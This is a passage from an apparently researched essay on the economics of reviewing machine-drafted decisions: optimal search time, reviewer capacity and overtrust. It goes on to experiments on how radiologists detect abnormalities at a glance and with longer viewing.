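Under these conditions, the review that raised the number of wrong outcomes to 115 leaves only 20 wrong outcomes, even though the first reviewer's verdicts are the same. Whether a quick check is worth making therefore depends heavily on what happens after an objection.

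A second reviewer can help without being infallible. Suppose the second reviewer has the same d′ of 1.5, judges each file independently and makes the final decision, and that both kinds of wrong outcome again do equal harm. Because 24% of the files that reach this reviewer are wrong, the best threshold is a likelihood ratio of 3.2 instead of 19. The second reviewer upholds about 15 of the 30 justified objections and 6 of the 95 mistaken ones, which reduces wrong outcomes from 50 to 41. A single reviewer using the best criterion reduces them only to 47. The advantage shrinks if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

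### How long to search

Lijo works out how long a check should last by treating it as a search for an error that may not be there. The formula, introduced earlier, comes from *Search and Screening* (1946), a report the mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote for the US Navy. The report was still confidential when Koopman (1957) presented similar results by different methods in an academic journal, in *The Theory of Search*. The searcher looks steadily and never gets a better idea of where the error is, so an error that is still hidden is equally likely to be found in any given minute. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average search time.

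Let c be the cost of an error that gets through and R the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds, both in minutes. Compared with no check, a check of V minutes saves on average

q(c − R)(1 − e^(−V/κ)) − V

At the start, each minute of checking saves q(c − R)/κ minutes of later trouble and costs one minute of the reviewer's time. Checking is therefore not worth starting unless the error base rate is above

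κ/(c − R)

Above that rate, the benefit of each further minute shrinks as the search goes on. The reviewer should stop when another minute saves only one minute of later trouble, which happens at

V = κ · ln(q(c − R)/κ)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the cut-off is 5/590, or about 0.85%. With the reference queue's 5% base rate, the best check lasts 8.9 minutes, finds 83% of the errors and saves an average of 15.6 minutes per file, net of the time it takes.

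Lijo concludes from this that a check of the best length always leaves the same share of drafts wrong, 0.85%, as long as the base rate is above the cut-off. If 20% of the drafts are wrong, the best check takes 15.8 minutes and leaves 0.85% wrong, just as the 8.9-minute check does when 5% are wrong. Each tenfold improvement in the drafting machine shortens the best check by about 11.5 minutes, but the finished work gets no better until the machine is good enough for people to stop checking it. Making errors easier to find does improve the finished work. If clearer references to the source documents halved κ, the share of errors that got through would also halve.

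### Time spent before anything can be found

We can now add the two-minute start-up from the earlier example, during which the reviewer is getting oriented in the file and can't find anything. The start-up time and every figure below that depends on it extend Lijo's model and don't come from his paper.

The initial two minutes don't change how long the best further search is, but the whole check now has to save enough time to cover them too. At the old cut-off of 0.85% it doesn't, because the search alone saved barely as much time as it took. The base rate has to rise to about 1.85% before any check saves as much time as it takes, and that check lasts 5.9 minutes. Files are therefore worth opening only if errors cause an average of at least 11 minutes of avoidable trouble per file.

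| Error base rate | Minimum useful time | Best time | Share of errors found at the best time | Minutes saved per file at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | no check | 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 4.2 min | 6.3 min | 58% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 2.4 min | 10.9 min | 83% | 13.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 min | 14.3 min | 92% | 39.7 |

The minimum informative time is two minutes in every row, but the minimum useful time depends on how common errors are. At a 5% error rate, a check of two and a half minutes just breaks even, while one of eleven minutes gains far more. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer needs more than four minutes to gain anything.

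With these costs, the best review time shortens to about six minutes as errors become rarer, then drops straight to zero. A three-minute check is not the best choice at any base rate, so the organisation should either review for at least about six minutes or skip the review.

Because of this jump, a small improvement in the machine can let more errors through. When 1.9% of drafts are wrong, the best policy is to check them all, which leaves 0.85% of the finished work wrong. If the machine improves so that only 1.8% of drafts are wrong, the best policy is to stop checking, and the share of finished work that is wrong more than doubles to 1.8%. Total cost still falls slightly because reviewers no longer spend time checking, but the people affected by the errors are worse off unless c fully reflects the harm to them.

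### A little time for every file, or enough time for some

Many reviewers have a fixed amount of time and cannot choose how many files arrive. Suppose a reviewer has 240 files to check in a 480-minute working day, which allows two minutes per file if the time is split evenly. If getting oriented in each file takes two minutes, the reviewer will spend the whole day doing that and find nothing.

| Files reviewed, chosen at random | Minutes per file | Share of all errors found |
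|---|---|---|
| 240 | 2 | 0% |
| 160 | 3 | 12% |
| 120 | 4 | 16% |
| 80 | 6 | 18% |
| 48 | 10 | 16% |
| 24 | 20 | 10% |

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each of 80 files finds about 18% of the errors, which is close to the most they could find in the day. The other 160 files go out unread, and an accurate record would list them as unreviewed.

This result depends on the start-up time. If the reviewer could find errors from the first second, as in Lijo's original formula, spending two minutes on every file would find 33% of the errors, while spending six minutes on a third of the files would find 23%. The longer reviews find more errors once the start-up time exceeds about 20 seconds. A brief review of everything therefore suits items that can be understood at a glance, such as photographs or one-line transactions, while files that take minutes to understand call for fuller review of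 fewer files.

Choosing files at random wastes time if the reviewer knows which ones are more likely to be wrong. As Lijo explains, Koopman's best plan searches only the places where the target is likely enough to be, and leaves each of them with the same remaining chance of a miss. The machine described earlier gets about 1% of routine claims and 30% of unusual ones wrong, so if 138 of 1,000 claims are unusual, the overall error rate is 5%. A reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds apart should spend 10.9 minutes on each claim, which takes 181 hours and finds about 41 of the 50 errors. If the reviewer can tell them apart, they should spend 20 minutes on each unusual claim and none on the routine ones, which takes 46 hours and finds about 40.

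Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the general constraint that the number of items multiplied by the minutes each needs at the required depth must not exceed the minutes reviewers have. If each of the 240 files needs 10.9 minutes, the queue requires about 2,600 minutes, more than five times what is available. When reviewers have too little time, either some items go unread or all of them get a thinner review, and more errors get through in both cases. The institution may not notice, because it can respond only to errors that someone detects.

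Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but cites some evidence from patent offices. When a promotion reduces an examiner's hours per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. That fits the prediction that reviewers short of time will lean towards approval.

If the workload keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only delays a backlog. Naito makes this argument about fields such as patents and academic publishing, where anyone can submit and AI makes submissions easier to produce. If the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which the work exceeds their capacity by only 2.6 years. He therefore proposes limiting how much work enters the queue.

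### The cost of trusting a machine too much

The best checking time depends on the base rate of errors, so a reviewer who misjudges that rate will check for the wrong length of time. Lijo calculates the loss for a reviewer who believes a machine makes m times fewer errors than it does. If the true and believed rates are both above the cut-off and there is no start-up time, the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft.

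Suppose that 10% of the drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. With Lijo's costs, the reviewer checks each draft for about 50 seconds when it warrants more than 12 minutes. Measured time falls by about 12 minutes per draft, including less time spent on repairs. But ten times as many errors get through, and once the time spent dealing with them is counted, the organisation loses 33.5 minutes per draft. If each check needed two minutes of start-up time, this reviewer would not check the drafts at all.

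Trusting the machine too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. If 5% of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer believes that 50% are, the extra checking takes 11.5 minutes per draft, but the errors it finds offset some of that time and reduce the net loss to 7 minutes. An organisation that is unsure of a machine's error rate therefore has good reason to guess high.

Lijo's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026 and reports no new data on people. In its one experiment, a language model reviewed short financial briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up one line of a filing at a time. Lijo instructed the model to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of nine lines was worth making when more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong. When the model was told the true error rate, it looked up either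 nothing or all nine lines in 96% of its reviews, and it switched from nothing to all nine at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the model that the error rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true rate, none did. In every review that missed an error, the model had not looked up a line that would have exposed it. This supports the claim that misplaced trust lets errors through by reducing effort, at least in a program that follows costs written into its instructions. It is weak evidence of how a tired employee would behave.

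To study people, Lijo can only reinterpret other researchers' results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, handled it badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with the model and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo divides the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in wrong answers and finds that the model was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have thought that a mistake in an experiment mattered little. Lijo concedes that the published data are not enough to tell which.

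### How far the assumptions hold

The search model allows at most one important error per file. If a file contains three that are equally hard to find, the reviewer finds the first after an average of 1 minute 40 seconds of searching instead of 5 minutes. A shorter check can therefore be worthwhile if one error is enough to send the whole file back. But if the reviewer repairs that error and approves the file, the other two remain.

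False alarms make checking less worthwhile. Suppose one correct file in ten draws a mistaken objection that takes 10 minutes to clear up. This adds about a minute to the average time per review and, with a two-minute start-up, raises the cut-off from 1.85% to about 2.1%. If each objection takes an hour to clear up, false alarms can easily take more time than the review itself.

De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential formula fairly realistic in many military applications but a poor fit in others, and solved the problem of distributing effort without assuming any particular formula. The exponential formula is probably also a poor fit for a reviewer with a checklist, because the search ends when every box is ticked. When Lijo reran his model with two other detection curves, the best time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share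 of errors that got through was no longer constant. But too much trust still didn't improve the work in any of 12 comparisons, so the direction of that effect is more reliable than figures such as 33.5 minutes.

Lijo also assumes that the reviewer keeps going for the planned time even after finding an error. A reviewer who stops at the first error lets through slightly fewer errors as the drafts get worse, from 0.84% when 2% of the drafts are wrong to 0.60% when 30% are, but this changes little in practice.

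The assumption that the reviewer knows the error base rate is harder to defend. An organisation can only learn the rate by checking files thoroughly. According to Lijo, it needs 352 audited drafts without a single error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. The same formula gives 161 drafts for the 1.85% cut-off. Six-minute checks are not thorough enough for these audits because they miss 45% of the errors. The audits must also cover the same kind of work, since a clean record on routine claims is not evidence about unusual ones.

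Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that when people cannot attach definite probabilities to events, information can have negative value, depending on their attitude to that ambiguity. The rule that free information never hurts therefore holds only where the probabilities are well defined, and there is rarely a firm estimate of the rate for a newly installed machine.

### Reasons to check when the arithmetic says not to

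The calculation treats the error base rate as fixed, but people may take more care when they expect someone to check their work. Suppose that 1.5% of a team's drafts are wrong, which is below the 1.85% cut-off, so a six-minute check of every draft loses about a minute per file. But if the team's error rate would rise to 3% without review, dropping the checks would lose 18 minutes per file, while keeping them takes up about 10 in total. This argument is weaker for machine-written drafts, because a machine's error rate doesn't fall when a person is watching, although its supplier may respond to complaints.

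Deterrence also requires some chance of getting caught. Two-minute reviews that find nothing will deter people only until they notice that the reviews never report an error. Six-minute reviews of a random third of the files give each error an 18% chance of discovery, and nobody can predict which files will be reviewed.

Another argument for reviewing everything is that someone should be accountable for each decision. A person who loses a benefit may want a named official to answer for it, whatever that official's hit rate. Naito's analysis assumes that responsibility stays with a person or an organisation, so reviewers cannot fulfil their duty by blaming the machine. But an official who has two minutes for a file that takes two minutes to understand will answer for errors that nobody could have found in that time. Naito calls this position a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from the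 anthropologist Madeleine Elish. If an organisation wants signatures for accountability, it can openly account for the time they take, which in the example is a full day's work for 240 signatures, and use another method to detect errors.

The calculation is least helpful for errors nobody has predicted, because their frequency, the damage they do and the time needed to find them are all unknown. Rare errors can still justify a check if they do enough damage. With a two-minute start-up, an error that occurs once in 10,000 files is worth looking for if it does more damage than losing about 1,800 hours of work, roughly one person's working year. Releasing the wrong prisoner or mislabelling a drug could easily do more damage than that. The 1,800-hour threshold assumes the reviewer would find the error as quickly as a familiar one, which is optimistic for an error nobody has thought to look for.

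This is a better argument for occasional long reviews than for quick reviews of everything. A reviewer with half an hour can follow up an odd detail that fits no known type of error, and random selection gives every part of the queue a chance of that attention. One discovery can be worth far more than correcting a single file, because once the organisation knows a kind of error exists, it can search the whole queue for it, including files it has already approved.

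## Experiments that show experts an image for a fraction of a second

The earlier example assumed two minutes of start-up time, but for medical images researchers have measured how soon an expert's verdict becomes better than a guess. They show the expert an image for a fraction of a second and ask whether it looks abnormal. Radiologists beat chance after seeing a mammogram for a quarter of a second, which is too short to look at both breasts in turn. Their minimum informative time for mammograms is therefore at most a quarter of a second, though after so brief a look they usually can't say where the problem is.

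### Gist perception

People can use a photograph's overall statistics to tell what kind of scene it shows before they identify any objects in it, an ability psychologists call gist perception. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) cites experiments in which people told natural scenes from man-made ones after 20 to 30 milliseconds (ms).

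These statistics describe texture, such as how much fine and coarse detail a picture has and which way its edges run. In one test that Raat and colleagues describe, researchers made artificial images with the same texture statistics as a photograph but no recognisable objects. People who saw the images for 200 ms could not tell them from the originals. Viewers seem to get mostly texture information from a glance that short.

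*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) explains gist perception with a theory of two visual pathways. A selective pathway recognises one or very few objects at a time, and attention controls what enters it. A non-selective pathway takes in average properties of the whole image at once but cannot reliably identify objects. On this theory, a reviewer could sense through the non-selective pathway that an image is abnormal, but would need the selective pathway to find out why.

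People have a lifetime of practice recognizing streets and beaches. Radiologists who read thousands of mammograms (breast X-rays) a year might develop a similar sense of what a normal one looks like.

### The first flash experiments

In *Interpreting Chest Radiographs without Visual Search* (1975), Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine reported an early test with chest X-rays. They showed each film for 200 ms, too briefly for a deliberate search. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (2022), experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a d′ of 1. Those figures imply that the radiologists also mistakenly saw abnormalities in roughly a third of the normal films.

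Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, flashed chest films containing small lumps in the lung. Accuracy depended on how visible the lumps were and on exposure times up to 180 ms, so a few hundredths of a second could make a difference for these films.

Kundel and Nodine proposed that a radiologist first forms a global impression of the film, which then directs the eyes to places that need checking. Later recordings of eye movements fit this idea. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an experiment in which radiologists looked directly at two-thirds of the cancers within a second of seeing a mammogram. But they may have spent part of that second on ordinary searching. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a 2019 review, notes that attention can shift faster than the eyes, so a radiologist may have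 found the target before the first eye movement.

### Radiologists and cytologists

In *The Gist of the Abnormal*, Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013) tested whether experts can sense an abnormality without locating it. They recruited 55 radiologists, 38 cytologists (who examine cells for signs of disease) and 60 people with no experience of such images. Each radiologist saw 100 mammograms, and each cytologist saw 120 micrographs of cells from cervical smears. Half of the images were abnormal, and the abnormalities in the mammograms were subtle.

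Each image appeared for between 250 and 2,000 ms. The viewer then rated how abnormal it looked on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings above 50 as "abnormal". Before rating the image, all the cytologists and 15 of the radiologists also clicked where they thought the abnormality was, on a blank screen or an outline of the breasts.

The radiologists had a d′ of about 1 and the cytologists about 1.2. The non-experts scored about 0.25 on both kinds of image, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. When experts correctly called an image abnormal, the radiologists clicked on the abnormality only 15% of the time and the cytologists 16%, no better than random clicking. Experts who were more confident that an image was abnormal were no better at locating the abnormality.

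Evans and colleagues concluded that the experts were responding to a signal spread across the whole image. If they had just happened to look at the right spot, they should have been able to click on it. Raat and colleagues report that other researchers have found a partial exception. When a mammogram contains a single mass, radiologists can sometimes tell roughly where it is.

### Whether a longer glance helps

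If performance had stayed the same from 250 to 2,000 ms, a reviewer would have learned nothing more by looking at an image for two seconds instead of a quarter of a second. The speed-accuracy function would have levelled off within 250 ms, far below the d′ of 2.5 to 3.0 that Evans and colleagues give for expert radiologists at work. Any further improvement would then have to come from another process, presumably a search of the image part by part.

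The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that an abnormal image gets a higher rating than a normal one.

| Exposure | Radiologists | Cytologists |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 64% | 71% |
| 500 ms | 65% | not tested |
| 750 ms | 65% | not tested |
| 1,000 ms | 66% | 77% |
| 2,000 ms | 72% | not tested |

The radiologists' scores hardly changed between 250 and 1,000 ms. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), although a test of that size could have missed a real improvement. At 250 ms they scored 14 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and at 2,000 ms they scored 22 points above it. Different groups of radiologists saw different exposures, so part of that increase may come from differences between the groups rather than the extra time. The cytologists all saw images at both of their exposure times, and they clearly did better with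 the longer one.

Much of the signal is therefore available within 250 ms, and a longer glance probably adds to it. These experiments cannot establish the minimum time experts need to get information from an image, because experts beat chance even at the shortest exposure.

A d′ of 1 may overstate what a radiologist learns from a glimpse. In the standard model, it would produce an area under the ROC curve of 76%, but the radiologists' areas correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5 to 0.8. Their ratings evidently do not fit that model well.

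### What the experts were responding to

Evans and colleagues looked for the source of the signal in four experiments with 49 breast radiologists, using half-second exposures. To test whether radiologists were noticing differences between the two breasts, they paired breasts from different women, which removed the natural symmetry even in normal cases. Performance fell but stayed above chance. With a single breast on the screen, radiologists still had a d′ of 1.16.

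The radiologists also saw images of the opposite breast from women who had cancer on one side only. These images contained no visible abnormality, yet the radiologists could distinguish them from images of healthy women's breasts with a d′ of about 0.6.

Another experiment removed either the fine or the coarse detail from the mammograms. With only the fine detail left, d′ was 0.96, close to the 1.06 for intact images, but with only the coarse detail it was 0.26. The researchers had some reason to expect the opposite, because people usually pick up the coarse structure of an ordinary scene first.

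In the last experiment, radiologists saw small patches that each covered about an eighth of a breast. When a patch came from a woman with cancer but didn't include the tumour, d′ was between 0.33 and 0.40. Evidence from independent patches adds up like evidence from independent moments, so eight such patches would multiply d′ by √8, to about 0.9 to 1.1. That is close to the result for a whole breast, as we would expect if the signal were spread across the tissue.

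The abnormality ratings had almost no correlation with two other radiologists' ratings of breast density in the same images, even though dense tissue is a known risk factor for cancer and would be easy to see at a glance. In *What Makes up the Gist of Abnormality in Mammograms?*, Evans and Kyle-Davidson (2024) continued the search by computer. They compared patches of normal and abnormal tissue on 90 texture features at several scales, and found differences at more than one scale. Their conference abstract describes the images and reports no new tests of radiologists.

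### Mammograms from before the cancer was visible

If the signal does not depend on a tumour, it might appear before the tumour does. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms of single breasts for half a second each (*Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*). The images were divided into five groups of 40, including mammograms that showed no sign of cancer even in retrospect but came from women who later developed it.

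The median reader's area under the ROC curve was 81% for current cancers, 65% for the opposite breast, and 55.5% (a d′ of about 0.2) for the early mammograms without visible signs. Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 50% on those early mammograms, far more than would by guessing.

But all the readers saw the same images, so an accidental difference between the 40 early mammograms and the 40 normal ones would have raised everyone's score. Brennan and colleagues found no significant difference in density between the two groups, and when they dropped the two early mammograms with the highest ratings, the readers as a group still beat chance. These checks make it less likely that a couple of odd images produced the result, but a new set of mammograms would be a stronger test.

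*Gist processing in digital breast tomosynthesis* (Wu, D'Ardenne and colleagues, 2019) tested a newer technique that records the breast as a stack of thin slices. Sixteen radiologists watched the slices as a film lasting 1.5 seconds on average, then marked the likeliest position of a lesion and rated the case. Their ratings were still better than chance when they marked the wrong place, and radiologists with more experience of tomosynthesis did better. The result matters for quick checks because tomosynthesis normally takes longer to read than an ordinary mammogram, and such a short film leaves little time to examine any one slice.

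The next table converts these results into hit and false-alarm rates at a neutral criterion, where the viewer favours neither verdict. These rates are calculated from the standard model and may differ slightly from those given by the ratings in the experiments.

| What the expert sees | d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast with cancer, half a second | 1.16 | 72% | 28% |
| Round figure for a glimpse | 1.0 | 69% | 31% |
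| Opposite breast, half a second | 0.6 | 62% | 38% |
| Patch of tissue without the tumour | 0.33–0.40 | 57–58% | 42–43% |
| Early mammogram with no visible signs | 0.2 | 54% | 46% |
| Normal expert reading | 2.5–3.0 | 89–93% | 7–11% |

### What a reviewer can do with a d′ of 1

A d′ of 1 is much better than guessing, but too low to base a final decision on. In breast screening, about 3 women in 1,000 have cancer, according to Evans and colleagues. Among 1,000 women, a radiologist who relied on a glimpse and used the neutral criterion would flag two of the three women with cancer and 308 healthy women. Only about one in 150 flagged women would have cancer, and the 690 women not flagged would include one with cancer.

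Screening programmes in North America recall about 10% of women for further tests and miss 20–30% of cancers. A reader with a d′ of 1 who used a criterion strict enough to match that recall rate would miss about 61% of cancers.

The glimpse is more useful for deciding which images to examine further. The flagged 31% of the queue contains 69% of the cancers, so a hospital could give those images a longer reading or a second reader. Evans and colleagues suggest extra scrutiny for images that feel abnormal, but warn against declaring an image normal because it feels normal. As the earlier calculations showed, whether such a weak signal justifies the extra reading depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

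A reviewer who has only glimpsed an image also can't explain an objection. If they say only "Something looks wrong with this scan," a colleague won't know where to check, and whoever drafted the decision won't know what to correct. If the next person searches and finds nothing, they will probably dismiss the objection, even if it was right.

Such an objection may still contain information. Brennan and colleagues cite studies of women whom radiologists recalled because something felt wrong, although no one could locate a cancer. Over the next 3 to 10 years, those women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large, aggressive cancers as women who had not been recalled. An auditor at the time would have counted these recalls as false alarms. The radiologists seem to have detected something about the patient, though not an error that anyone could have found in the image.

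The same person may react differently to an image on a second viewing. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists glimpsed the same mammograms in two sessions. No radiologist's ratings agreed well between sessions, and agreement between different radiologists was poor, with a correlation of 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's first impression is therefore weak evidence, but averaging several people's ratings might cancel out some of the noise. When Brennan and colleagues averaged the ratings of their two best readers for the early mammograms, the area rose to 71%, compared with 67% and 65% for the two separately. They chose these readers after seeing the scores, so the advantage would probably be smaller on new images.

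*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) tested whether a glimpse provides evidence that careful reading misses. Nineteen radiologists rated 60 cases, 19 of them with cancer, once after a half-second flash and once under normal viewing conditions. The paper concludes that the first impression adds evidence that both detailed human inspection and a computer's analysis miss. This supports recording a first impression alongside the full reading rather than in place of it.

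### Attempts to train the skill

If non-experts could quickly learn to read the gist of an image, an organisation might train reviewers to do this. Raat and colleagues showed 15 people with no medical training a total of 6,480 mammograms over nine sessions. After each mammogram, the participants learned only whether it was normal or abnormal, and nobody told them what to look for.

Their average d′ on a half-second test rose from 0.27 to 0.38, which was not a statistically significant change, and fell back to 0.26 about a week later. Nine participants tended to improve during the training. As a group, they did significantly better on the test immediately afterwards, even on mammograms without a visible lesion, but they also lost most of their gain within days.

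The participants' criterion changed more than their sensitivity. They became much more willing to call an image abnormal, and the averages imply that the hit rate rose from about 57% to 71% while the false-alarm rate rose from 46% to 57%. Testing them only on abnormal images would have made the training look more effective than it was.

*Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023) reported a better result with pictures of tissue under a microscope. After brief training that adapted to their performance, 20 novices could detect and categorise abnormalities better than chance from half-second exposures. How quickly someone had learned what normal tissue looks like was related to some parts of this ability. The two experiments used different images and training methods, so it is hard to say why one worked better.

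Even experts seem to need regular practice to keep this skill. Raat and colleagues note that radiologists' performance in these tests correlates with the number of cases they read in a year, not with their years of experience. A senior official who now reviews only a few files a month may therefore be worse at judging them at a glance than a busy junior.

### From the laboratory to a quick review

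The images in these experiments differed from a working queue, most obviously because far more were abnormal, so the results do not establish that an experienced reviewer needs only a moment. Half the images in the 2013 experiments showed an abnormality, and four-fifths of those Brennan and colleagues used came from women who had cancer or would develop it. With a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion, a flagged image has a 69% chance of being abnormal if half the images are abnormal, but a 0.7% chance at the rate of abnormality found in screening.

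The experiments may have been harder than normal work in some ways. Evans and colleagues left out obvious cancers and the bright specks of calcium that can accompany cancer, because detecting a bright white spot in half a second would have been less interesting. Radiologists see these in practice and might spot some at a glance. The researchers also shrank the mammograms to fit on a screen, which could have weakened a signal that lies mostly in the fine detail.

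Radiologists at work also have more to look at than participants in most of the experiments, who saw a single view and nothing else. A screening examination usually includes several views of each breast, and the radiologist may have earlier mammograms and a medical history to compare them with. The extra material can resolve doubts that one image leaves open, but nobody can take it in within half a second.

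The experts' ratings had no consequences for any patient. A radiologist who has to justify a recall may use a very different criterion from a rating of 50 out of 100. A recall also requires the radiologist to say which part of the breast needs more tests, and the experts failed at that task.

The exposure time is also much shorter than the time a verdict takes. In the speed-accuracy experiments described earlier, people had to answer as soon as a signal came, but here they could think for as long as they liked after the image disappeared. The readers in the experiment by Brennan and colleagues took 25 to 40 minutes to rate 200 images, or 7.5 to 12 seconds per image. A hospital that copied the procedure would need to allow that much time. Half a second is enough to view the image, but an approval logged half a second after a file opens leaves no time for the judgment that followed the viewing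 in the laboratory.

The radiologists in the 2013 experiments had an average of 18 years' experience and all read mammograms as part of their daily work, so the non-experts' d′ of about 0.25 is the better guide for a reviewer who is new to the material. The researchers could not distinguish that score from zero, but the novices whom Raat and colleagues tested before training scored about the same, so anyone may be able to pick up a faint signal. With a neutral criterion, a d′ of 0.25 would give a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 45%.

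### Whether files and texts have a gist

A page of a document also has an overall look. An experienced caseworker might notice at a glance that a form is half empty, a letter is unusually short or the signature block is missing. For layout errors like these, the minimum informative time could be well under a second.

Most errors in a decision or an argument leave the layout unchanged. If a clerk types 5,400 instead of 4,500 as a claimant's income, the page looks almost the same. Deleting "not" from a legal conclusion reverses its meaning but barely changes its appearance. To find either error, a reviewer has to read the text and compare it with something else, which is more like searching an image slowly than getting its gist at a glance.

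Experts can detect cancer at a glance because the disease, or whatever raises the risk of it, goes along with changes in tissue far from the tumour. To detect an error in a file this way, a reviewer would need similar signs elsewhere in the document. Carelessness could produce them. An author who rushes may enter a wrong figure on one page and leave typing mistakes and uneven formatting on many others, and a reviewer who has read thousands of files might learn to distrust the messy ones. The messy pages would be like the opposite breast, which can show signs of cancer without containing a tumour.

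The connection between a letter's appearance and its accuracy depends on how the author makes errors. A careful writer can get the law wrong in a tidy letter. If a standard template or a computer program gives every letter the same polish, the wrong ones may look as good as the right ones, and a reviewer who relies on appearance will be reassured by all of them.

An organisation could use the method of the medical-image experiments to measure how much its caseworkers learn from the look of a page, which the medical results cannot show. It would show experienced staff pages for half a second each, ask them to rate each one, and compare the ratings with the results of a full audit. About 50 pages with errors and 50 without would be enough to distinguish a d′ of 0.5 from zero by two standard errors. The organisation should report the results separately for each kind of error.

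## Studies of image readers who work faster or slower

After a glimpse, an experienced radiologist can tell abnormal images from normal ones with a d′ of about 1, but has little idea where the problem is. At work, radiologists spend seconds on a chest X-ray and minutes on a CT scan, which shows the body as a stack of X-ray slices. Experiments show that the first few seconds add a great deal. How much the later minutes add depends on the kind of image and on why the radiologist would otherwise have missed something.

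### The first few seconds

In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) showed four observers chest X-rays of 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. The observers viewed each film for 0.25 seconds, 1 second, 4 seconds or as long as they liked. The researchers compared hit rates at a fixed false-alarm rate of 20%, so that a change in the observers' threshold for reporting cancer would not be mistaken for an improvement in detection. The d′ values below are calculated from those rates with the standard model.

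| Cancer | Viewing time | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.25 s | 70% | 1.4 |
| Obvious | Unlimited | 98% | 2.9 |
| Subtle | 0.25 s | 30% | 0.3 |
| Subtle | Unlimited | 74% | 1.5 |

At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 films showed a subtle cancer, observers who saw each film for a quarter of a second would catch 15 of the cancers and raise 190 false alarms. With unlimited time, they would catch 37 and miss 13, with the same number of false alarms. Detection fell considerably when viewing time dropped below four seconds.

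Readers given unlimited time may not have looked for very long. *Chest "gestalt" and detectability of lung lesions* (Oestmann, Greene and colleagues, 1993), which reports a later experiment with the same four viewing times, found that readers with no time limit looked at a film for an average of only 4.0 seconds. The results therefore show what people detect in the time they choose to take, but not whether a full minute would have revealed more of the subtle cancers.

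The 1993 experiment also tested whether a careful scan can replace the overall impression. Three readers saw 60 films, sometimes turned sideways or upside down, which makes the chest look unfamiliar without removing any detail. Rotation made cancers harder to detect at both short and long viewing times. The researchers concluded that systematic scanning cannot fully compensate for a disturbed first impression. But the readers spent only 0.4 seconds longer on the rotated films, so they hardly tried a slower scan.

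### Three ways to miss a nodule

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest films for nodules, small lumps that can be early lung cancers. They divided the misses into three kinds. In a search error, the eyes never come near the nodule. In a recognition error, they pass over it too briefly for the reader to notice anything odd. In a decision error, they rest on it long enough for the reader to notice something, usually taken to be about a second, but the reader still doesn't report it.

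More time can prevent a search error if the reader spends it on unexamined parts of the film, and a recognition error if the reader spends it looking longer at the abnormality. A reader who makes a decision error has already looked at the evidence and judged it harmless. That reader needs better knowledge, another image for comparison, or a lower threshold for reporting an abnormality, though a lower threshold also produces more false alarms.

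Decision errors seem to be common on chest films. *Detection or decision errors?* (Manning, Ethell and Donovan) found that observers had looked at most of the nodules they missed for long enough to detect them. *Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection* (Manning, Barker-Mill and colleagues) found that observers who looked at a spot for more than three seconds and then decided it was normal were never right. A long hesitation before an approval may therefore be a sign of error.

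In one experiment, radiology residents searched each image and then looked at it again. In one session, a computer circled every place where their eyes had rested for more than a second in total. With the circles, the residents' performance improved by 16%, and they found more nodules without raising more false alarms. In the control session they took a second look without circles, and the extra time alone didn't change their performance.

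Making readers cover the whole film may not help either. In another experiment, readers who saw chest films one section at a time found no more nodules than readers who saw each film whole, and they raised more false alarms. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes a comparison between people and a program that scanned images at random. For the first ten seconds, both covered about as much of a chest film and found nodules about equally well. After that, people covered more of the film, but this did not significantly change how many nodules they found.

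CT scans leave much more room for search errors. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports an experiment in which 13 radiologists searched lung scans containing 157 nodules. On average, they searched only 26.7% of the lung tissue in 3 minutes 16 seconds. At that pace, searching all of it would take about 12 minutes.

The radiologist who found the fewest nodules looked at or near 100 of them and found 47. Of the 110 nodules that reader missed, 57 were ones the reader never looked near, which a longer search might have found. The reader looked at or near the other 53 but did not report them. Readers who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules, although the correlation was only moderate.

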